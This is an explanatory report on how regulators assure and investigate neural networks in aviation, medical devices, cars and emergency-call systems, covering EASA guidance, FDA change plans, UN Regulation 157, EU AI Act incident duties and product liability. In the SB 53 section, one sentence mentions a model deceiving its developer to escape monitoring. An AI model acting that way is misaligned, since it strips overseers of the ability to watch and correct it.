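At the data stage, the developer must be able to trace each dataset to its source and repeat every operation on it. The test data must share no examples with the training data. If the system later misses a white glider against cloud, the developer can use the dataset records to check whether the training data included any white gliders and who labelled them. Only retraining could confirm that a lack of white gliders caused the miss.

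No requirement for the aircraft determines training settings such as the loss function. EASA accepts that learning produces "derived requirements", which may not be traceable to higher-level requirements. The developer has to justify each one and pass it to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system. A reviewer can then at least find out who chose the loss function and why.

EASA also requires the developer to analyse how much the result changes when some training examples change or when training starts from different random weights. This addresses the problem D'Amour and colleagues found, in which networks with equal test scores behaved differently outside those tests. If the results varied widely, the developer would know that the training procedure is unreliable, but not which differences in the weights matter.

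### Covering the conditions instead of the code

The independent check at the end of the W-shaped development process has to serve the same purpose as code coverage in ordinary software. Among other things, EASA asks for tests that cover all pairs of conditions in the operational design domain.

Suppose the camera system has ten conditions, each divided into five ranges. There are 45 pairs of conditions with 25 combinations each, so the tests must cover 1,125 combinations. There are nearly 9.8 million combinations of all ten conditions. Testing pairs should reveal that the network misses aircraft in haze when the sun is low, but it may not reveal a failure that also requires the other aircraft to be white. EASA separately asks for test data that cover the whole domain with the "necessary level of completeness", but the developer has to argue what level is necessary.

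No tool can settle that argument yet. In *MLEAP*, a two-year study for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues tested methods for checking whether data are complete and representative. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect the answer, and no method could isolate even a few of them. They concluded that all the methods "remain fuzzy" and need careful analysis by experts. This is a serious weakness because so much of learning assurance depends on the data. If the experts do not think of white gliders, the data will probably pass the check without including any.

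The substitute for searching for orphan code is even weaker. EASA wants developers who buy a ready-made network to deactivate its unused functions. But removing the label "bird" from the network's outputs only hides its ability to detect birds, because the weights behind that ability remain.

### How well will the network do on new data?

EASA asks for a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the network may do in service than in development. One version in its guidance comes from statistical learning theory:

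gap < √[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d measures how flexible the type of network is. Larger networks generally have a larger d.

For a small network with d = 10,000, trained on a million examples, and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap between error rates in development and in service is 0.23. The bound therefore allows a network with a 2% error rate in development to have a 25% error rate in service. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

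A large separate test set gives a much tighter bound, because the size of the network then no longer matters. If the developer fixes the network before looking at the test data, a standard bound is

gap < √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)],

where n is now the number of test examples. With 100,000 independent test pictures and the same δ, the gap is less than 0.4 percentage points. This is strong evidence about how often the network will fail, as long as the pictures resemble what the camera will see in service. It does not reveal why any of the failures happen.

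### Limits on what a network may control

EASA combines these checks with a limit on how much can depend on the network. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Initially, EASA will not accept level A or B software in the learned part of a system. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled training data, it will accept nothing above level D. It also rejects networks that keep learning in service, because the network in the air would soon differ from the one that passed the tests.

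EASA attributes the limit to a lack of experience and a lack of accepted ways to meet its hardest objectives. The amount of testing required also supports the limit. For large aeroplanes, regulators expect a failure associated with level C to occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one at most about once in a billion. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 300,000 hours without a failure to support the first figure by testing alone. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would reach that total in one year, but they would need 10,000 years to support the second figure.

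### European rules in draft and the American approach

EASA's 2024 guidance is a concept paper rather than law. On 10 November 2025, the agency took its first step towards binding rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as "a new set of detailed specifications" on AI trustworthiness, which responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal leaves room for "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas".

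EASA, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, says organisations will have to define each AI system's operational domain and show that their data represent it. They will also have to keep their datasets traceable and independent of one another. Developers may update a network only by retraining it outside service and following a documented change process. The proposal also keeps an initial limit on how critical an AI system may be.

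NPA 2025-07 is a general framework, and a second proposal is meant to connect it to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for this work, lists the regulations the agency intends to amend, from airworthiness to air traffic control. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* dates the second proposal to 2026, but the list of recent work that EASA presented that September did not include it. The list did include a draft third issue of the concept paper, on which EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, and systems that operate with nobody present.

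The industry standard that should supply the detailed methods is also late. SAE and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards organisation, are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025) and aimed to publish by the end of that year. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The title has also changed from a "Process Standard" for products using AI to "considerations" for systems that use machine learning, a narrower subject.

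The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken a more gradual approach. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles instead of objectives for each stage of development. The FAA plans to work within existing safety requirements, start with low-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing and needs a different kind of assurance. This approach leaves more room for unusual designs, but manufacturers know less in advance about what evidence will be enough.

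The FAA has also sponsored work on a more radical alternative, the Overarching Properties, which are not official guidance (Tan 2026, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*). An applicant has to show that the product has three properties, but does not have to follow a set process. "Intent" means the developer has correctly described what people need the product to do. "Correctness" means the product does it. "Innocuity" means anything in the product beyond what the description requires does no unacceptable harm.

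Innocuity would replace the ban on orphan code with a requirement that such code be harmless. That suits a network better, but it is hard to prove that part of a network is harmless when nobody knows what that part does, so an applicant would probably have to rely on tests or a runtime guard.

### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

Makers of medical devices often want to retrain a network after approval, for example when hospitals buy new scanners. A significant change to a device normally requires a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. Changes that follow this predetermined change control plan need no new submission.

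The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024. It recommends three parts:

- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- a protocol for each change, covering the data, retraining, tests and release of the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

The FDA also recommends linking each planned change to the parts of the protocol that apply to it. This makes each change traceable to its tests, but it doesn't trace requirements to the network's weights.

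Consider an invented device that flags possible bleeding on brain scans. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the network for a new model of scanner. It does not allow the maker to add other diseases or to use the device on children. The maker retrains the network and tests both versions on scans that it has kept apart:

| Scans with bleeding | Limit set in the plan | Old version found | New version found | Result |
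|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | At least 88%, with 95% confidence | 420 of 500 | 455 of 500 | Pass |
| Existing scanners | A loss of at most 2 points, with 95% confidence | 920 of 1,000 | 918 of 1,000 | Pass |
| Existing scanners, patients with earlier brain surgery | A measured loss of at most 5 points | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | Fail |

On the new scanner, the updated network finds 91% of the bleeds. The lower limit at 95% confidence is

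0.91 − 1.645 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 500) = 0.889,

or 88.9%, just above the required 88%. On existing scanners, suppose the update corrects 14 cases and breaks 16. The net loss is 0.2 points, and the maker can be 95% confident that the true loss is below about 1.1 points.

The update still fails because it misses five more bleeds in patients who have had brain surgery, so the maker cannot release it under the plan even though the average results are good. The plan revealed this regression, which would not have shown in the overall score, only because someone thought to test this group separately.

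The result also doesn't show the cause. The new training scans may have included too few of these patients, or the random seed may have led to a worse model by chance. The drop could also be a chance result of the test. If five answers change at random, all five change for the worse once in 32 times, and a maker that checks many small groups will sometimes see this. The maker can add more scans from such patients and retrain. It should then test on fresh scans, because it used the old ones to decide what to change. EASA gives a similar warning about test data in its guidance. If the maker would rather relax the 5-point limit, it has to go back to the FDA.

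Setting the limits in advance matters because people are tempted to accept a result that looks good. Tan took a similar approach to an engineering task in which an AI model wrote a program for the shape of a wing part. The shape passed all 23 checks, and the calculated stresses were favourable. But Tan had decided beforehand to accept the stresses only if they stayed stable as the calculation became finer. There wasn't enough evidence that they did, so Tan referred them to an engineer instead of passing them automatically.

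### Cars: limited conditions and a safety argument

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency has to approve a driving system before it goes on the road. Europe, Japan and many other countries require approval first, based on rules they agree on at the United Nations.

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention. It originally allowed them only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. A later amendment raised the speed limit to 130 km/h. On roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, the software should rarely encounter a person pushing a bicycle, as Uber's software did in Tempe. The restriction makes that failure less likely but does not correct the network. It works only if the system can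 detect when the car is leaving the permitted conditions.

The regulation also contains requirements precise enough to test. When a slower car cuts in, the system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, at the moment the other car enters the lane, is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. If the car behind brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by v²/12 metres before the speeds match. At speed v, that distance corresponds to v/12 seconds, and the extra 0.35 seconds allows for a delay. With a difference of 10 metres per second, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The regulation also requires that the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

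An examiner can have another vehicle cut in front of the car on a test track and measure the result without defining what a car looks like in pixels. If the car crashes, the system has indisputably failed. Records from the car may then show whether it detected the other vehicle late or braked late, but they will not show why a network detected it late. A pass is evidence only for the scenarios tested and others much like them, and drivers cut in under far more conditions than anyone can stage.

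Manufacturers therefore also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) lists the usual elements. A goal claim states what the argument should establish, the context describes the system and where it will operate, and a strategy divides the argument into parts. Assumptions and justifications record what the reasoning depends on.

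For the lane-keeping system, one claim might be that it prevents a collision in every cut-in where the regulation requires it to. The evidence would include track tests and simulations, and one assumption would be that the brakes can deliver 6 metres per second squared. On a wet road that allows only 3, the car in the example would need 20.2 metres instead of 11.8. An investigator who reads the safety case after a crash in the rain can find the false assumption quickly. But if the brakes worked and the network failed to detect the other car, the safety case leads the investigator only to a claim about the network's test results.

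ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024, applies this kind of argument to AI in road vehicles. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) calls it an emerging "automotive-AI assurance specification". The specification covers the AI component's safety requirements, datasets, testing and checks after release. It builds on two older standards, one for malfunctions and one for systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. Most errors by a trained network are of the second kind. The specification is voluntary unless a regulator or customer demands it.

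The UN is extending its rules beyond lane keeping. In January 2026, its working party on automated vehicles agreed on draft global rules for automated driving systems in general and sent them to WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle regulations, for a vote in June. Under the draft, manufacturers would need an audited safety management system, a safety case, track and road tests, and monitoring in service. Each manufacturer would have to justify its own operational design domain instead of accepting a single one written into the regulation. This makes the rules useful for many more vehicles, but approval also depends more on how well the authority can challenge the manufacturer's argument.

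### Is measured performance better evidence than links?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "interpretability and traceability" are essential throughout a system's life. It considers a system unsuitable for safety-critical work if nobody can follow how it makes decisions, and it rejects the idea that labeling a system "AI" justifies a lower standard of understanding.

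The association has a good point about repair, because engineers cannot use learning assurance to trace a failure to a few faulty lines of code. Tests on representative data can also miss a function that only an unusual input triggers. In ordinary software, traceability links might expose such a function. A developer can follow every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a network with a dangerous fault, because most of the steps control how people work rather than what the network computes.

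However, complete traceability links do not show that software is safe, as the Ariane 5 and drone cases illustrate. Testing a network on 100,000 well-chosen pictures directly measures how often it fails, which counting links cannot do.

Measured results are better evidence than traceability when failures are fairly common and engineers can sample the conditions in which they occur. A hospital deciding whether to trust a scan reader should prefer a good trial to a perfect set of documents. Measured results lose this advantage when the conditions are missing from the test data, or when failures are very rare and nobody can run enough tests. Traceability does not prove that such failures are absent either, but it gives reviewers something to inspect besides past results.

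Regulators can also ask for both kinds of evidence in different parts of the same system. Tan cites Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal that when engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, the design around it should compensate. For example, engineers might have only test results for the camera network, but check its output with a conventional guard whose code they can trace fully to its requirements. If the guard relied on transponder signals from other aircraft, though, the system would still depend on the network to detect a glider without a transponder.

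## What do regulators require after a failure whose cause is unclear?

No approval process prevents every failure, and a neural network may harm someone long before anyone knows why it failed. The law has to specify what the network's maker and users must do until the cause is known, and who pays for the harm if the cause is never found.

In an invented example set in the European Union in March 2028, a man calls for an ambulance because his wife feels sick and has jaw pain, which can be signs of a heart attack. A neural network that ranks emergency calls gives his a low priority. The ambulance takes 40 minutes, and she dies. The network may have ranked the call low because its training data included too few calls like this one, because an update the week before changed its behaviour, or because a bad phone line garbled the words.

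To prevent another death, an engineer needs to know why the network ranked the call so low. Most legal duties depend instead on whether the low ranking contributed to the death. These duties can therefore apply before the engineer has an explanation, and they sometimes end without one.

### Which European duties apply, and when

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or ranking emergency calls, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift. The Act calls the system's developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses it, here the ambulance service, the "deployer".

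The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these rules in July 2026:

| Duty | Listed uses, such as emergency calls | Safety components of products |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs (Articles 12 and 19) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Correct or withdraw a faulty system (Article 20) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
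| Monitor the system after sale (Article 72) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* accordingly lists incident reporting as already in force. The earlier date probably has little practical effect, because the amendment also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

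The high-risk rules apply to a system put on the market before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. If the system is meant for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public ambulance service that bought the network in 2026 might therefore have none of these duties at the time of the accident. The rest of the example assumes that the system went on sale in January 2028.

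### What the logs have to contain

A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and oversee its daily operation. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

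For other systems, the provider has to work out what is relevant. A log with only the call's time and priority would be enough to prove that the network ranked the call low. But without the recording, the weights and the settings, nobody could rerun the ranking to test whether the phone line or the update was responsible.

The provider must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Six months may be too short for the woman's family, who normally have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. A provider could argue that it lawfully deleted the logs before the family found a lawyer.

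### Reporting before the cause is known

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets the deadlines for reporting a serious incident to the authorities. They run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
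| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

These deadlines are maximums. In most cases, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The first report may be incomplete.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), a malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened in the same form without it. This applies the counterfactual test from engineering to the system as a whole. The link can also be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The ambulance case is similar, so the provider should report it even if a human dispatcher approved the low priority.

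However, the draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by users. A provider could claim that the dispatcher should have noticed the symptoms, and whether it has to report the incident might then depend on the question that an investigation is supposed to answer. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* similarly criticizes the Act as vague about when an incident is serious. The Commission had not published its final guidance by the end of July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

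The report normally goes to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in the country where the incident happened. If one company developed both the emergency-call system and the general-purpose model it runs on, the report goes to the European Commission's AI Office. Medical devices have their own reporting system, so Article 73 requires reports about them only for breaches of fundamental rights.

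### Investigating without spoiling the evidence

After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. Examples in the Commission's draft include software updates, overwritten training data, disabled monitoring tools and edited log files.

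This could delay an urgent repair, but the conflict is easier to resolve for a network than for a damaged machine. The provider can copy the weights, data, code and logs, inform the authorities and then change the installed version. Investigators can use the copies to run the call through the network as it was before the update, or to rerun it with a clean transcript in place of the garbled words. Testing the training data would take longer because it requires retraining.

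Unlike NASA's rules, the Act does not specify how far back the investigation must go. Article 73 requires only "the necessary investigations". A provider might find that the old version ranked the call correctly, restore it, and never learn what the update had changed.

### Restricting the system and checking the correction

The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem. A market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report of a serious incident.

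Seven days is rarely enough to trace a fault in a network's training, but it is enough to restrict the network's use. The ambulance service could have people rank every call, or send every caller who mentions chest or jaw pain to a dispatcher. Both measures work whichever suspected cause is right, as long as the words "jaw pain" come through clearly on the phone line.

Article 20 requires the provider to make the system comply with the Act, but it does not list the three checks for a verified fix. A provider may therefore correct this call without showing that the network now handles related calls or that it still ranks other emergencies correctly. Article 72 partly addresses this by requiring the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

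Monitoring produces evidence slowly. Suppose the network used to give a low priority to one heart-attack call in 200, a rate of 0.5%. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the new rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 heart-attack calls with no misses. A region with 50 such calls a month would need a year. The provider would learn sooner by testing the network on recorded calls from many regions, but only if someone has checked which callers had heart attacks.

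### General-purpose models and California's SB 53

If the emergency-call system runs on another company's large language model, and that model is powerful enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, the model's developer has a separate duty to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet this duty.

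The code is more explicit about causes than Article 73 is. A developer that signs it agrees to report the chain of events and include a root cause analysis. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. An unresolved incident needs an update at least every four weeks, and the final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Developers keep the records for at least five years, compared with a minimum of six months for logs under Article 19.

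Of these rules, this one comes closest to requiring a technical explanation of the failure. But an investigator can find most of the factors it names by examining conversations and safeguards. A developer could probably satisfy the code by reporting that a garbled transcript led to a bad answer, without tracing the answer to training data or to signals inside the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's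 internal use of the model, but it does not have to include a root cause.

Its threshold is also high. An incident qualifies if someone is killed or injured because a developer lost control of a model, or because someone stole or tampered with the model's weights. Other harm qualifies only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which under the law means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over a billion dollars of damage. If a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, that can qualify before anyone is harmed, provided it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. One late ambulance would almost certainly not qualify. The reports are confidential, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries each year.

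### Recalls that do not wait for an explanation

Under American vehicle recall law, the government can establish a defect without identifying the engineering fault behind it. In 1975 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about General Motors trucks whose wheels kept breaking, that a significant number of failures in normal use was enough. This reasoning also suits neural networks whose weights nobody can interpret.

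A manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days. It has to state:

- which vehicles are affected, how many there are, and what share of them probably has the defect
- what the defect is and how it endangers people
- the events and complaints that led to the decision
- how it will remedy the defect

The standard form also has a space for the cause. Owners do not pay for the remedy, which can be a repair, a replacement or a refund. A recall can be quick when the remedy is a software update, as in Waymo's school bus case.

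If NHTSA doubts a recall remedy, it can open a recall query, demand the manufacturer's test results and incident records, test repaired vehicles itself, and order a better remedy if the manufacturer has not done enough. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the software that checks whether drivers are paying attention while its Autopilot system steers. Four months later NHTSA opened a query, without needing access to the network's weights, because updated cars had crashed and its own early tests had raised concerns. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it.

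Incident counts can show whether a software remedy helped. Suppose a fleet had 12 incidents in six million miles before an update and 4 in the next six million. If the update had changed nothing, each of the 16 incidents would have been equally likely to fall in either period. The chance of four or fewer falling in the later one would be

(1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 2¹⁶ = 3.8%.

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to pick 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 incidents out of 16. So the improvement is probably real if the roads and traffic were similar.

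### Compensation when nobody can prove the cause

Compensation for the woman's family is separate from reports and recalls. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person must normally prove the damage, the defect and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

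The family can first ask the court to order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, but they must present enough facts to make their claim plausible. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the provider to present the evidence in an understandable form, because most families couldn't use a file of raw weights.

If the evidence still falls short, the court must presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations:

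| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

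The last row matters most for neural networks. Both of its conditions must be met, even after the manufacturer has disclosed evidence. Courts will judge case by case whether proof is too difficult, and Chambers and Partners' *Defective by Design* lists machine learning, complicated data and a long causal chain among the reasons for accepting that it is. The family has to argue that proof is too difficult but does not have to prove it.

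Claimants still have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and no rule of evidence can supply the medical facts. Suppose 80% of similar patients survive when an ambulance comes promptly and 40% survive when it comes 40 minutes late. Of 100 patients who wait, 60 die. If delay never saves anyone, 40 of those 60 would have lived with a prompt ambulance, so the chance that the delay caused the patient's death is 40/60, or 67%. If only 60% survive with a prompt ambulance, the chance falls to 20/60, or 33%, and the family would probably fail to show that the delay caused the death, even if the network had ranked the call very badly.

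An earlier ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on medical devices, cited in Chambers and Partners' *The New Product Liability Directive*, may help the family prove the defect. The court allowed every device in a group with a potential defect to be treated as defective, without proof that the particular device had failed. The argument seems even stronger for a network, because every installed copy of a version has the same weights. If another region can show that the same version often gives heart attacks a low priority, the family does not have to explain how the network does so.

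The provider has the right to rebut any presumption. It might show that every ambulance was busy, so a higher priority would not have brought one sooner. It might also run the call through the saved network to show that the ranking was correct for the words the network received, although the family could reply that the system should cope with bad phone lines. A provider that has kept good records and investigated properly can make these arguments much more easily, and this incentive is probably the directive's most useful effect on finding causes. It works only if cases get far enough for someone to present the evidence, and a private settlement could compensate the family but leave the cause unknown.

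The provider also avoids liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. A network's opacity should not be enough for this defence, because the test is whether anyone could have discovered that the network ranks such calls badly, and playing it a few hundred recordings might have shown that. The provider cannot avoid liability by showing that its own later update introduced the fault.

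### How much these duties reveal about causes

The European rules for high-risk systems are too new to have produced much evidence. The best available data are instead about the reports that listed American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for investors.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) examined 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. They could match 307 of these to 21 listed companies. They searched each company's annual, quarterly and special reports from the 12 months after each incident.

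| Most specific disclosure found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the harm in 84 of the 278 cases, as when a company whose driverless car has hit someone warns that driverless cars may injure people. In the other 194 it matched only one of them, so it was only loosely relevant.

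The result is fairly robust. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 incidents and found no disclosure that their keyword search had missed. The share of incidents without a substantive disclosure stayed at 97.7% when they extended the period to 24 months, and fell only to 92.5% when they left out the five companies with the most incidents.

These figures do not show that companies broke the law. American securities law generally requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, and one injury may not matter to the finances of a company as large as Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the 307 incidents. Disclosures tended to follow formal legal action or large costs, such as losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' driverless-car business, Cruise. Chincholikar and Chawla also did not search court records, company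 websites or safety regulators' files, where causes are more likely to appear.

Two other studies examined whether companies mention AI risks at all, a much easier standard because a company can meet it without mentioning any real accident. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) reports that the share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though the mentions were often generic. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared incidents with the types of risk that the companies involved had disclosed. Even with risks sorted into only seven broad groups, 42% of incidents involved a type that the company had never disclosed.

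Financial filings are therefore a poor way to learn why AI systems fail, and more of them would not help much. Recall reports are better. Waymo's report identified a specific software fault because the form includes questions about the defect and its cause. This suggests that regulators get causal information mainly when they ask for it directly, though one report is weak evidence.

The United States has no such form for AI systems in general. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal by the Future Society, a nonprofit, for a national database of AI incidents, like those for aviation and medical devices. A database would make repeated failures easier to spot. Explaining them would also require records of the system's version, the input, and any experiment that tested the suspected cause.

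### What makers and injured people object to

Manufacturers can object that they must report a death before they know whether their system contributed to it, and that a claimant's lawyer may later use the report against them. The objection is partly fair, because a ten-day report will often be wrong about the cause. But the Act allows an incomplete report, and other ambulance services using the same network need a warning more than a full explanation of the failure.

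They also complain about the cost of complying. The EU partly accepted this in the July 2026 amendment, which cites late technical standards and late national preparations as reasons the burden was heavier than expected.

Their most serious objection is that the presumptions may make a manufacturer pay for damage its product did not cause, merely because the product is complicated. Bird & Bird's *Has the Revised Product Liability Directive Reversed the Burden of Proof* raises this worry in its title. The directive has not reversed the burden, or at least not fully, since the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. When the evidence is poor, mistakes will happen whoever bears the burden. It seems fairer for the manufacturer to bear their cost, since it chose the technology and holds the records.

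People who have been harmed have reason to think the rules are still too weak. The family may never learn that a network ranked the call, and they cannot ask for its logs without a plausible claim. "Likely" may also mean different things in different countries. The standard could make a claim much easier in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be firmly convinced, but may change little where claimants already win by showing that something is more likely than not, as in Ireland. In *New evidence law in product liability* (2025), CMS also expects the effect to depend on national laws and on how judges apply them.

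The directive also covers only some kinds of harm: death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), lost or corrupted data, and damage to property, unless the property is used only for business. If a mislabelled battery burned down the recycling plant, an injured worker could claim for the burns under the directive, but the plant could not claim for its crusher. Someone who loses a job or a loan because of a biased network generally cannot use the directive either, even though the Commission's draft treats such discrimination as a serious incident that the provider must report. The *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that consumer organisations can now bring collective actions under the AI Act, which may help when a network has treated many people in the same way, but those people would still have to rely on other laws for compensation.
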